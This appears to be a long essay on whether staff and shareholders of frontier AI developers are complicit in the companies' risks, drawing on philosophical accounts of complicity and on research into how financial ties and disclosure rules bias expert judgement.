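An employee with shares contributes to the company through their work, but most shareholders don't work there. Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, examined whether shareholders might be responsible for a company's wrongs because they make those wrongs possible, because they profit from them, or because the company acts for them.

There is little reason to think that most shareholders make the wrongs possible. People who bought shares in Anthropic's November offering helped give the company $81.3 billion, but someone who buys a share now pays its previous owner, not Anthropic. The purchase may support the share price a little, which helps the company raise money and pay staff in shares later, but one small investor's effect on a company worth more than $1 trillion is close to zero.

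Sandbu also argues that profiting from a company's misconduct doesn't make someone responsible for it. An investor can bet on the company's share price through an option, a contract with another investor, and gain about as much from the misconduct as a shareholder would. Sandbu finds it absurd to hold someone responsible for the company's acts because of such a bet. Similarly, investors in a burglar alarm company may profit when burglaries rise, but that doesn't make them the burglars' accomplices.

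The remaining basis for complicity is delegation. A company's founders set up a board to act for them, and when they sell their shares, the buyers take their place. Sandbu argues that the board therefore acts for the shareholders, so they are complicit in what it does. Lenders only have a contract with the company, so they bear much less responsibility.

*The Ethics of Shareholding*, a paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, uses a similar idea to argue that buying the shares can be wrong even for someone with no influence:

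1. It is generally wrong to let others commit a series of wrongs on your behalf if you can prevent this without violating their rights.
2. A company pursues its main activities on behalf of each of its shareholders.
3. A small investor can't stop the company's wrongs, but by not buying its shares they can stop it from committing them on their behalf.
4. So it is wrong to buy shares in a company that persistently does wrong, unless you are able and willing to stop it.

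The second step depends on shareholders choosing the directors and being able to remove them. This is less true of Anthropic than of most companies, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, so small shareholders who put money into the company never had much authority to delegate.

Shareholders might also deny that they authorised anything reckless. If Alice asks Beryl to deliver a message on time, she doesn't normally authorise Beryl to break the speed limit, and *The Ethics of Shareholding* allows for limits of this kind. Shareholders could point to Dario Amodei's promise on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as safety requires. This defence gets weaker each time the company breaks such a promise and they keep their shares.

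People who own shares through a fund have a better excuse. Smith points out that investors in an index fund can't leave out a company they object to, that trustees often choose the fund manager for a pension scheme, and that some countries require people to save through state funds. She concludes that shareholders take part in the stock market, not in any particular company. In her view, they are responsible for what they gained from wrongdoing but not for the wrongdoing itself.

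Smith argues against Kutz, who took a middle position. Kutz wrote that shareholders "have done nothing wrong by purchasing stock", but he would make them pay for the damage if the company can't. Each would pay in proportion to their shares, with no upper limit. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes a disaster, pays out everything it has and still owes the victims $500 billion. An official whose fund held $2,000 of its shares would owe $1,000, and a researcher with $2 million would owe $1 million. Company law normally protects both of them from having to pay.

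Kutz's proposal is attractive because it would give shareholders a reason to care about accidents. It is less useful against the outcome that critics of frontier AI fear most, human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Other philosophers have asked what people owe when they benefit from a wrong they didn't contribute to. Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that even people who couldn't avoid the benefit may owe the victims something. Goodin argued in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013) that people should give up such gains even if they are innocent. Avia Pasternak's *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014) deals with people who accept the gains willingly and have more to answer for.

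An employee who negotiates for more shares in an AI company accepts the gains much more willingly than an official whose index-tracking pension fund holds some. But a researcher who turns down equity still benefits from a company that recklessly endangers the public if it pays them a salary of $550,000 a year.

Giving the money away only partly meets this concern, because these duties are owed to the victims and donors usually choose causes they like. The problem is smaller if the wrong is putting everyone on Earth at risk, because a gift that pays for malaria nets then goes to some of the victims, though the donor still chooses which ones.

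A passive shareholder mainly profits from what the company does. They contribute very little to it unless they bought new shares from the company, and whether they endorse it depends on how freely they chose the investment. Someone who picks Anthropic's shares because they expect it to win the AI race endorses the race in a way that someone who holds AI shares through a workplace pension doesn't.

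### George the chemist

Many people defend their work at a frontier developer by saying that someone worse would otherwise do it. The best-known example of this argument comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and can't find a job. His wife has to work to support them, which strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the older man points out that it will continue whether or not George takes the job. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

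If only the results matter, George should accept, because his family gains and the research slows down. Williams disagreed. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, more than for what others do. George's opposition to these weapons is also part of what his life is about. Telling him to set it aside because of a rival's plans attacks his integrity, since it treats him as a means to the best total outcome and ignores the commitments that make his actions his own.

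Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and all 20 will die if he refuses. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, though he denied that this was obvious.

A serious objection is that integrity can be self-indulgent. If the weapons kill more people because a keener chemist worked on them, George's clean conscience does not help the victims. But George's effect on the research may be smaller than it looks, because the rival who loses the job may take his zeal to another weapons laboratory. Similarly, an engineer whom Anthropic turns down may go to OpenAI.

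Gardner gives a more useful answer to the argument from replacement, using the example of an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Even if he is right, he can use other people's deals to justify his own only if he makes his own to prevent theirs. But he sells arms for money, so the fact that someone would replace him is irrelevant to why he does it.

By this standard, George could justify taking the job if he took it to slow down the research, but he could not use the rival as an excuse if he took it for the salary and only thought of the rival afterwards.

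A financial stake also matters to complicity because it obscures a person's motives, which has little to do with how much they contribute. An employee may say they joined a frontier developer to keep a more reckless person out of the job, but if they have $5 million in shares, the money is another possible reason. Outsiders can't tell which reason motivates them, and the employee may not know either. A rough test is whether they would have taken the same job for a university lecturer's salary. Joe Carlsmith gave both kinds of reason for accepting equity, which is more honest than most people are but doesn't show how much each one counted.

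A safety researcher does good by being better at the job than the person who would replace them, whereas George does good only by being worse at his job than his rival, which he would have to hide from his employer. George would also have to work against his deepest commitment, while a safety researcher's work may express theirs, which is to stop AI from causing a catastrophe.

But integrity can also count against staying. A researcher who has come to believe that no company should build these systems, but stays until the next batch of shares vests, is much more like George than is a colleague who thinks Anthropic does more good than harm.

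### Four people and one release

Suppose a frontier developer releases a model although its executives know that it might help someone to start an epidemic, and the worst happens. Four people had a tie to the company:

- A safety researcher with $2 million in shares ran tests that the company needed for the release and raised no objection.
- A second safety researcher did the same work, but receives only cash.
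- An outside evaluator used free access to the model to test it.
- An official whose duties included AI safety had $200,000 in an index fund, of which $2,000 was in the company's shares.

The table gives the likely verdict on each person under the three main accounts, and under the view that a company acts on behalf of its shareholders.

| Person | Causal contribution (Gardner) | Taking part (Kutz) | Degree of blame (Lepora and Goodin) | Acting on the shareholder's behalf |
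|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with shares | Complicit | Complicit, and owes a share of the repair | Highest of the four | Complicit |
| Researcher paid in cash | Complicit | Complicit | Slightly lower | Not complicit on this ground |
| Evaluator with free access | Complicit if the report helped the release | Complicit if the testing was part of the release process | Low, unless the report was decisive | Not complicit |
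| Official with an index fund | Complicit only if they failed to use their powers | Owes a small share of the repair, but not blameworthy for the fund | Close to zero for the fund | Complicit, with a strong excuse |

The two researchers are complicit to almost the same degree under all three main accounts. This supports the critics who say that changing how a company pays its safety staff doesn't deal with complicity. The two differ sharply only on the view that the company acts for its shareholders. Oddly, that view makes an official with $2,000 in a fund complicit on a ground that doesn't apply to the researcher who ran the tests.

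Whether the evaluator is complicit depends much more on how the developer uses the report than on the free access. The access hardly matters because the developer gives it to the evaluator, so it can't be a contribution to the release. If the company needed a favourable report before it could sell the model to hospitals, the evaluator contributed to the release. If the evaluator published a warning and the company went ahead anyway, the evaluator contributed nothing to the wrong and did what they could to prevent it.

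Kutz and Gardner could disagree about an evaluator whose favourable report was a formal step in the process but had no influence because the executives had already decided. Kutz would probably call this evaluator complicit for knowingly taking part. Gardner would not, if the report made no difference to what the executives did.

The official's shares are almost irrelevant on all of these accounts except the last. If the official had the power to delay the release, saw the evidence and did nothing, Gardner could call them an accomplice even if they owned no shares. So although rules on officials' holdings can protect their judgement, they do very little to prevent the wrong an official is most likely to be complicit in.

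### Whether building frontier AI is a wrong

These verdicts are easy to reach because the executives in the example did something clearly wrong. People can only be complicit in a wrong, so critics who want everyone to leave the frontier developers need the stronger premise that building the most capable AI models is wrong even when a company follows its own safety rules. Many arguments about whether researchers should resign are really about this premise.

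The best case for complicity is that the companies impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. If a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone alive, the expected number of deaths is about 8 million. A drug company that exposed people to a risk like that without asking them would be doing something terribly wrong, even if nobody died. On this view, a developer that takes the risk and avoids disaster by luck has still done wrong, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has.

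Accounts of complicity differ on whether luck matters. If a company acts recklessly but happens to cause no harm, Gardner's account and Lepora and Goodin's would still apply to its staff, because the staff contributed to a reckless act. Kutz's demand that shareholders pay for the damage would not apply, because there would be no damage.

People impose small risks on others all the time, by driving to work or running a power station, and nobody thinks all of this is wrong. Lawford-Smith notes that a risk may be permissible if it is small enough or serves an important enough end, though consumers can seldom say this about buying a T-shirt. AI developers have a stronger case, because their models might help cure diseases. How much this excuses depends on the size of the risk, and estimates differ enormously. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million can reasonably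 compare Anthropic to a power station, but Carlsmith can't, because he put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits.

Someone could also accept that the risk is high but argue that building frontier AI is justified overall, since others will build it with less care. This applies the argument from replacement to a company instead of a person. If Gardner is right, the argument works only if the company builds AI in order to keep worse developers from leading. A company with that aim should be willing to stop if its rivals verifiably stop, and to give up revenue when safety requires it. A company that would carry on regardless is in the same position as the arms dealer.

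Gardner adds that a justified wrong is still a wrong, even though the person had good enough reason to commit it. If a company has a sound justification, its employees may therefore have nothing to feel guilty about, but the people who bear the risk can still complain that nobody asked them.

Most researchers are uncertain about these questions, and Lepora and Goodin's account allows for honest mistakes. Someone who considers the arguments carefully and wrongly concludes that the work is justified deserves less blame than someone who knows it isn't. But the account doesn't excuse a person who could and should have known better. If a researcher avoids reading critics because owning $2 million in shares makes their arguments unpleasant, that ignorance is partly the researcher's own fault., Shares can therefore deprive a researcher of one of their best excuses, even when they barely increase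 the researcher's contribution.

### Complicity worth accepting

Even if the work is complicit, it may be right to do it. Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees, and that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Their book draws on humanitarian work like Lepora's for Médecins Sans Frontières. An aid agency may have to give a warlord supplies before he will let it feed people who would otherwise starve. The book also discusses the Rwandan refugee camps, where aid reached people responsible for the genocide along with everyone else.

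They would rather admit the wrong than explain it away by pointing to good intentions, because admitting it affects what people do. An aid worker who thinks good intentions settle the matter has no reason to keep checking how much food the warlord takes, while one who admits that the food strengthens the warlord will look for ways to give him less and will notice when he is taking so much that the agency should leave.

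A safety researcher could reason in the same way. Suppose they believe that their company is endangering the public, but that only someone inside it can test its newest model before release. If the tests are likely to prevent a disaster, they should probably stay. The case for staying is weaker if the researcher could do equally useful work at a university, because they could then do the same good without being complicit. It is also weaker if outside evaluators get the same access as employees, as Anthropic has promised.

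This defence justifies taking the job more easily than holding the shares. An aid worker who has to give the warlord a tenth of the food isn't entitled to a commission on it. The safety tests would be just as useful if the researcher were paid only in cash, so their usefulness can't justify accepting equity.

Drake Thomas and others who plan to give away most of their equity have a separate argument for accepting it, since the donations might save many lives and the money would otherwise stay with the company and its other shareholders. That may justify taking shares even from a company that does wrong, if the money does enough good, but it doesn't justify keeping the rest.

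## Whether money changes expert judgement

The arguments about complicity apply even to a researcher whose judgement is perfect. Adam Scholl and Drake Thomas disagree about the separate question of whether owning shares changes how an honest expert reads the evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this on safety staff, but psychologists, economists and medical researchers have studied similar questions for decades.

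### How an honest judgement shifts

Self-serving bias is the tendency to see whatever benefits oneself as fair or true. In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people to imagine that two workers had done the same job, one for seven hours and the other for ten, and that the seven-hour worker had received $25. People who imagined working the ten hours themselves thought they deserved $35.24, while those who imagined the other person working them thought $30.29 was fair.

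*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on how having a stake in a dispute affects people's judgement of it. In one, pairs of people read the evidence from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One person took the motorcyclist's side and the other the driver's. Before negotiating, each guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for an accurate guess. People on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 more on average than people on the driver's side, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When people learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence, the gap shrank to about $6,900 and 6% of the pairs failed to settle.

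The participants had all read the same pages and had the same reason to guess accurately, so most of the bias came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. A safety researcher who owns shares in an AI company already has a financial stake when reading test results, and may be biased in the same way.

In another experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case also reduced the gap, from about $21,800 to $4,700. A developer could do the same with little effort by requiring whoever recommends a release to write out the best case against it. This may not work as well for someone with $2 million in shares, because the people in the experiment had no such stake.

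Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which a company's accounts stretched the rules. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half that an investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. The difference is modest, but the auditors had unusually good reasons to be careful. They had just left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form had the word "bias" in its title. They also earned nothing by pleasing their imaginary client.

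A second experiment put 112 members of the public into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an agent. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus if it was close to independent experts' figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

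The agents had no reason to lie in private, so they probably believed their own figures. They knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Thomas may be right that equity has little effect, but the experiment suggests that feeling sure of this is poor evidence that it is true.

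Jason Dana and George Loewenstein argued in *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry* (2003) that most rules on gifts to doctors treat bias as a deliberate choice, when it is usually unintentional and good faith doesn't prevent it. Self-interest works quickly and automatically, while professional duty takes conscious effort, so self-interest may already have made some of the evidence look weak by the time a conscientious doctor weighs it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), call a similar process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

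People notice money's influence on judgement more easily in others than in themselves. When Michael Steinman and colleagues surveyed trainee doctors in 2001, 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16% believed this of other doctors.

### Money and medical opinion

Medical researchers have compared what experts conclude with who pays them. In 1998 Henry Stelfox and colleagues examined a dispute over the safety of calcium-channel blockers, which lower blood pressure. They classified 70 articles on the drugs as supportive, neutral or critical, and asked the authors about their finances. Among supportive authors, 96% had financial ties to companies that made the drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical authors. Some authors had therefore criticised a product of a company that had paid them or funded their work.

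The same year, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. People with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of them, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference. The reviewers could all draw on much the same research, so they must have differed in which studies they chose or how they interpreted them.

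Money can also affect the research itself. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on this question in a 2017 review for Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies. Drug and device studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on one, keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment.

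Those checks would therefore have missed the cause of the difference. A company might, for example, compare its drug with a weak competitor or leave disappointing results unpublished. A frontier developer can similarly choose which dangers to test a model for and which results to release.

Rosa Ahn and colleagues (2017) examined lead investigators' financial ties to the drug's manufacturer in 195 drug trials published in 2013. At least one lead investigator had such a tie in 76% of the trials with positive results and 49% of those with negative results. After the researchers adjusted for who funded each trial, the odds of a positive result were still about 3.6 times as high when an investigator had a tie.

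Votes by FDA advisory committees are closer to a decision about releasing an AI model, because members judge whether a drug is good enough. In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed votes by almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members without financial ties voted for the company's drug about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for those with ties only to that company and about 84% for those who sat on advisory boards only for that company. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no bias towards it.

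A shift from 52% to 63% matters a lot if everyone on a panel has the same tie. If nine people vote independently and a majority decides, the panel approves about 55% of the time when each member has a 52% chance of voting yes, and about 79% of the time when each has a 63% chance. FDA committee members with ties usually served with others who had none, but at a frontier developer almost everyone who reviews a release owns shares in the same company.

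Very small payments are also associated with different decisions. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) studied nearly 280,000 doctors who treated patients under Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Almost all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a brand were more likely to prescribe it. Their odds of doing so were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant.

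In 2021, Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of drug company payments to doctors and prescribing. In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing of the company's drugs, more expensive prescribing or both. The other six found a link in some analyses but not in others. *All Gifts Large and Small* (2003) argued that gifts of negligible value can influence people without their realising it, and that rules banning only large gifts therefore make little sense. Drug companies evidently expected their marketing to work, since they spent $8,000 to $13,000 a year on each doctor, according to a study summarised in Bauer's *Gifts to Physicians from Industry* (2000).

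### Whether companies pay people who already agree

None of these comparisons proves that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may choose to pay people who already agree with them. Suppose 100 experts think a drug is good and 100 think it is poor. The manufacturer pays 80 of the first group and 20 of the second to give talks, and nobody changes their mind. A researcher would then find that 80% of the paid experts support the drug, compared with 20% of the unpaid ones. The tobacco industry had a strong incentive to choose its reviewers this way.

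In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021), Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller tested whether payments change what doctors prescribe or just go to doctors who already favour the drug. They compared each doctor's prescribing of a drug with the same doctor's earlier prescribing of it, so a lasting preference for the drug could not affect the result. Prescribing of the promoted drug rose in the months just after a payment. It had not been rising faster among these doctors before they were paid, so companies do not appear to have been choosing doctors who were already coming to favour the drug.

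*Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks* (2022), by Leila Agha and Dan Zeltzer, examined payments to doctors and prescriptions of new blood thinners. After a doctor received a large payment from a drug company, prescribing rose both for that doctor and for colleagues who shared patients with them. Agha and Zeltzer estimated that payments raised prescriptions of these drugs by 23% between 2014 and 2016, and that about a quarter of the increase came through colleagues. If opinions spread the same way inside AI companies, a safety researcher paid entirely in cash could still absorb some of the bias of colleagues who own shares.

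Researchers can also avoid this problem by studying rules that apply to everyone in a workplace. Slate's *Why Do Drug Reps Give Doctors Free Pens?* (2017) describes a study of 19 academic medical centres that restricted sales visits, after which doctors prescribed somewhat less of the promoted drugs. The centres set the restrictions, so the change didn't depend on which doctors liked meeting sales staff.

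These studies make it hard to believe that selection explains everything, but they are weaker evidence about why the payments work. A free lunch usually comes with a sales talk, and a doctor may prescribe the drug more often because the talk was informative. Carey and colleagues also found limits to doctors' loyalty. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had taken the manufacturers' money switched patients to cheaper generics just as quickly as other doctors.

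Experiments that assign pay at random avoid both difficulties. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper ran one with experienced loan officers from Indian banks (*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, 2015). The officers assessed real past loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers who were rewarded for approving loans, whether or not the borrower repaid, rated the same loans as less risky than officers whose pay depended on repayment did.

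This study may be the most relevant to AI companies, because it involved trained professionals who judged risk and whose pay encouraged them to let something go ahead. Safety staff have far more money at stake than those professionals did, but their pay seldom depends directly on one approval.

### How shares differ from fees and grants

Nearly all the medical evidence concerns meals, fees and research funding. Only about a tenth of the lead investigators in the trials in Ahn's study owned shares in the manufacturer, which is too few to say much about the effect of shares alone.

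The experiment with buyers and sellers compared three kinds of pay. Some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million that the price moved in their client's favour, which is a little like owning shares. A third group received $3 plus up to $10 if the client chose to reward them, which is much like the position of an evaluator hoping for another contract. The kind of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates. Moore and colleagues concluded that being answerable to one side mattered more than money.

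If so, Thomas is right that colleagues influence people more than equity does, and paying safety staff in cash would remove little of their bias. But the experiment had only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay, which is too few to settle this. Even if pay tied to the price had doubled the gap between the two sides' estimates, a study of this size would have failed to detect the difference about half the time. The incentive was also small, since an agent who moved the price by $8 million earned only an extra $4, which is unlikely to affect anyone as much as the prospect of buying a house.

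A third experiment, also with 112 people, varied how well the agents knew their clients. All the agents received the same fixed fee. Sellers' agents still valued the company about $5 million higher than buyers' agents did, and getting to know the client made no significant difference. So an outside evaluator who never socialises with a developer's staff could still become biased by working on its behalf.

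Research on company executives deals more directly with shares, but the results conflict. In 2006, Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon found that companies manipulated their reported earnings more when the chief executive's pay depended heavily on the share price. In 2010, Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker compared more closely matched companies and found no such pattern for accounting irregularities, and some signs of the opposite. Selection may affect these results too, since companies that pay executives mainly in shares may differ in other ways. Both studies measure how executives handled the accounts, which could reflect deliberate cheating more than biased judgement.

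Shares may have one advantage over fees, because a shareholder loses money if the product later fails, while a consultant keeps the fee. The loan officers were more cautious when their pay depended on repayment, and a safety researcher with shares has a similar reason to catch a fault that would embarrass the company next month. This incentive applies only to harms that would lower the share price while the researcher still owns the shares. It is much weaker for a danger that will appear in ten years, or for one so severe that the share price would no longer matter to anyone.

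Pham-Kanter's finding about exclusive ties also suggests that a person who owns shares in several AI companies, as Joe Carlsmith did before joining Anthropic, has less reason to favour one over another. But if the question is whether all of those companies should slow down, owning shares in every one widens the conflict of interest.

### Financial ties in AI research

There is much less evidence from AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, had at least one author who worked for a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was more than a third in 2024. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, and 18% at workshops.

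These figures measure how common such ties are, but not whether they bias anyone, because Bosten and Kleinberg did not compare the papers' conclusions. They also identified ties from the employer named on each paper, so they would have missed a professor who owned shares, received a company grant or was about to accept a job. The field's main professional body did not require authors to declare such interests, so those ties are hard to identify.

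In a review of nutrition research, studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies without industry money. Nobody has a similar figure for AI safety. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following researchers before and after they join a company, which would help in the same way as comparing doctors with their earlier selves. For example, a study could compare how strongly 100 safety researchers worded their warnings in the three years before and the three years after they moved to a frontier developer. It would also need a second group who stayed at universities, because AI itself changed a lot over the same years.

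In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses collected in the summer of 2024. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. After rounding, 0% of them named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations.

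Both differences fit the idea that money makes people complacent, but other answers don't. Company researchers worried more about hype (7% against 4%), although hype helps to sell AI, and about jobs (9% against 7%). Their employers also had an obvious financial interest in one question, whether AI companies should need creators' permission to train models on their work. In industry 43% said yes, compared with 47% in academic jobs, but the difference was not significant.

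The survey can't separate the effects of working for a company from the reasons people chose to work there. It also covered companies of every kind, so probably few of the respondents owned shares in a frontier developer. Only about one in twenty people invited finished it.

### Which way money pushes

The direction of bias is harder to predict for AI than in the medical studies, where a drug company wants doctors to think its drug is good. Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their own products to make them sound powerful or to bring in rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If they are right, equity might make a safety researcher too alarmed.

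Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argues against this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He points out that many company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Dario Amodei was debating whether superintelligence could destroy humanity. Alexander also argues that experts outside the large companies are just as concerned as those inside, citing a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers. Most were academics without a company affiliation, and over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more.

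The survey is good evidence that people don't need shares in an AI company to fear AI. It is weaker evidence that academics and company staff are equally worried, because the figure covers all respondents together. The overall result could look much the same if academics averaged 12% and company staff 6%, or the other way round. Alexander's individual examples are also limited evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, worked at Google until 2023 and began campaigning about the danger when he left. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. That fits the theory that money makes people complacent, but one case isn't enough to rule out an honest difference of opinion.

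*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2023 to an earlier survey in the same series. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%. Some researchers have criticised the surveys for asking about extinction without saying how it would happen. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that this encouraged "baseless speculation". Such wording could raise everyone's estimates, but there is no obvious reason it would hide a difference between academics and company staff.

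Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that compared AI experts with 88 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, most of whom had no career in AI to protect. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. If professional ties to AI mainly made people complacent, the experts should have been less worried than the superforecasters. However, the study may have attracted experts who already took the danger seriously.

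Experts may also disagree because some know more about AI safety than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers know little about the field's main ideas. Safety staff at frontier developers know these ideas well. This knowledge could raise their estimates of the risk while their shares lower them, and simply comparing their estimates with those of academics would show only the net effect.

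Some people with a great deal at stake are openly worried about AI. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In the July 2026 letter, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who asked for tools to slow AI down, Fortune (2026) reported.

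Opinion in the wider field has moved in the same direction. In the 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the enormous rise in the value of AI companies has not stopped many researchers from wanting slower development.

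None of this means that equity is harmless, because a general opinion about AI costs a shareholder very little. The financial effect of a judgement depends heavily on what the judgement is about:

| Judgement | Answer that helps someone with shares in one developer |
|---|---|
| Is our next model safe enough to release? | Yes |
| Is a rival's next model safe enough to release? | No |
| Will AI become extremely powerful? | Yes |
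| Should every company slow down? | Unclear, because a slowdown delays revenue but may protect a lead |

A researcher can sincerely put the risk of extinction at 10% and still be too lenient about their company's next release. That fear may even make them more lenient, if it convinces them that a careful company like theirs must stay ahead. This fits Shaya Zarkesh's account of working at Anthropic, where people had reasons to think badly of OpenAI. The surveys can't detect this kind of bias, because their questions are about AI in general.

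An experiment could test whether safety staff judge their own company's models more leniently. Researchers could recruit 200 safety staff from two frontier developers and give them all the same ambiguous test report on a fictional model. Half, chosen at random, would read that their own company had built the model, and the other half that the rival had. Random assignment would keep the result from being skewed by worried people choosing to work at some companies and not others. If 60% would release their own company's model but only 49% the rival's, the bias would be about as large as the one Pham-Kanter found among FDA advisers with exclusive ties. Repeating the experiment with staff who had sold their shares would give a rough idea of how much of the bias came from equity and how much from loyalty.

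## Whether the rules in medicine worked

Good intentions don't prevent a bias that people can't notice in themselves, so the case for managing financial ties depends on whether rules work better. Medicine has required experts to disclose their ties, limited or banned those ties, and excluded experts with ties from particular decisions. Researchers have measured the effects of most of these rules, usually by counting prescriptions or votes, because nobody records whether a doctor's judgement improved.

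### What disclosure does to the person giving advice

Disclosure is the most popular rule, partly because it lets people keep the money from their financial ties. In theory, people who know about a financial tie can discount the advice by the right amount. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this theory in 2005 in an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail.

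In one experiment, 147 students acted as estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed how much the contents of six jars were worth after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away. The advisers could examine the jars closely, and each wrote a suggestion for an estimator. Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers were paid in the same way, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators advised by this second group weren't told about the incentive, while the rest read about it in a notice in large type below the suggestion.

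The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average amount | Adviser earns more for accuracy | Adviser earns more for high guesses, hidden | Adviser earns more for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

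Disclosure made conflicted advisers exaggerate about twice as much. Their suggestions were $7.10 above their private estimates, compared with $3.32 when the incentive was hidden. The estimators seem to have become more sceptical, since the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by about $2.50, but this didn't offset the $4 rise in the suggestions.

The average guess of $18.14 under disclosure was almost exactly right only by luck. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice raised their average to about the right value while making individual guesses less accurate.

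Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to compensate when they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, addressed some weaknesses of the first. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, and advisers and estimators both knew a fair amount about them. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds, so a bad reputation could hurt the adviser. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average when their incentive was hidden and $255,394 when they had to write it out by hand for the estimator.

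People also find it hard to ignore a number after hearing it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, and first showed them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction, but the warnings made no significant difference.

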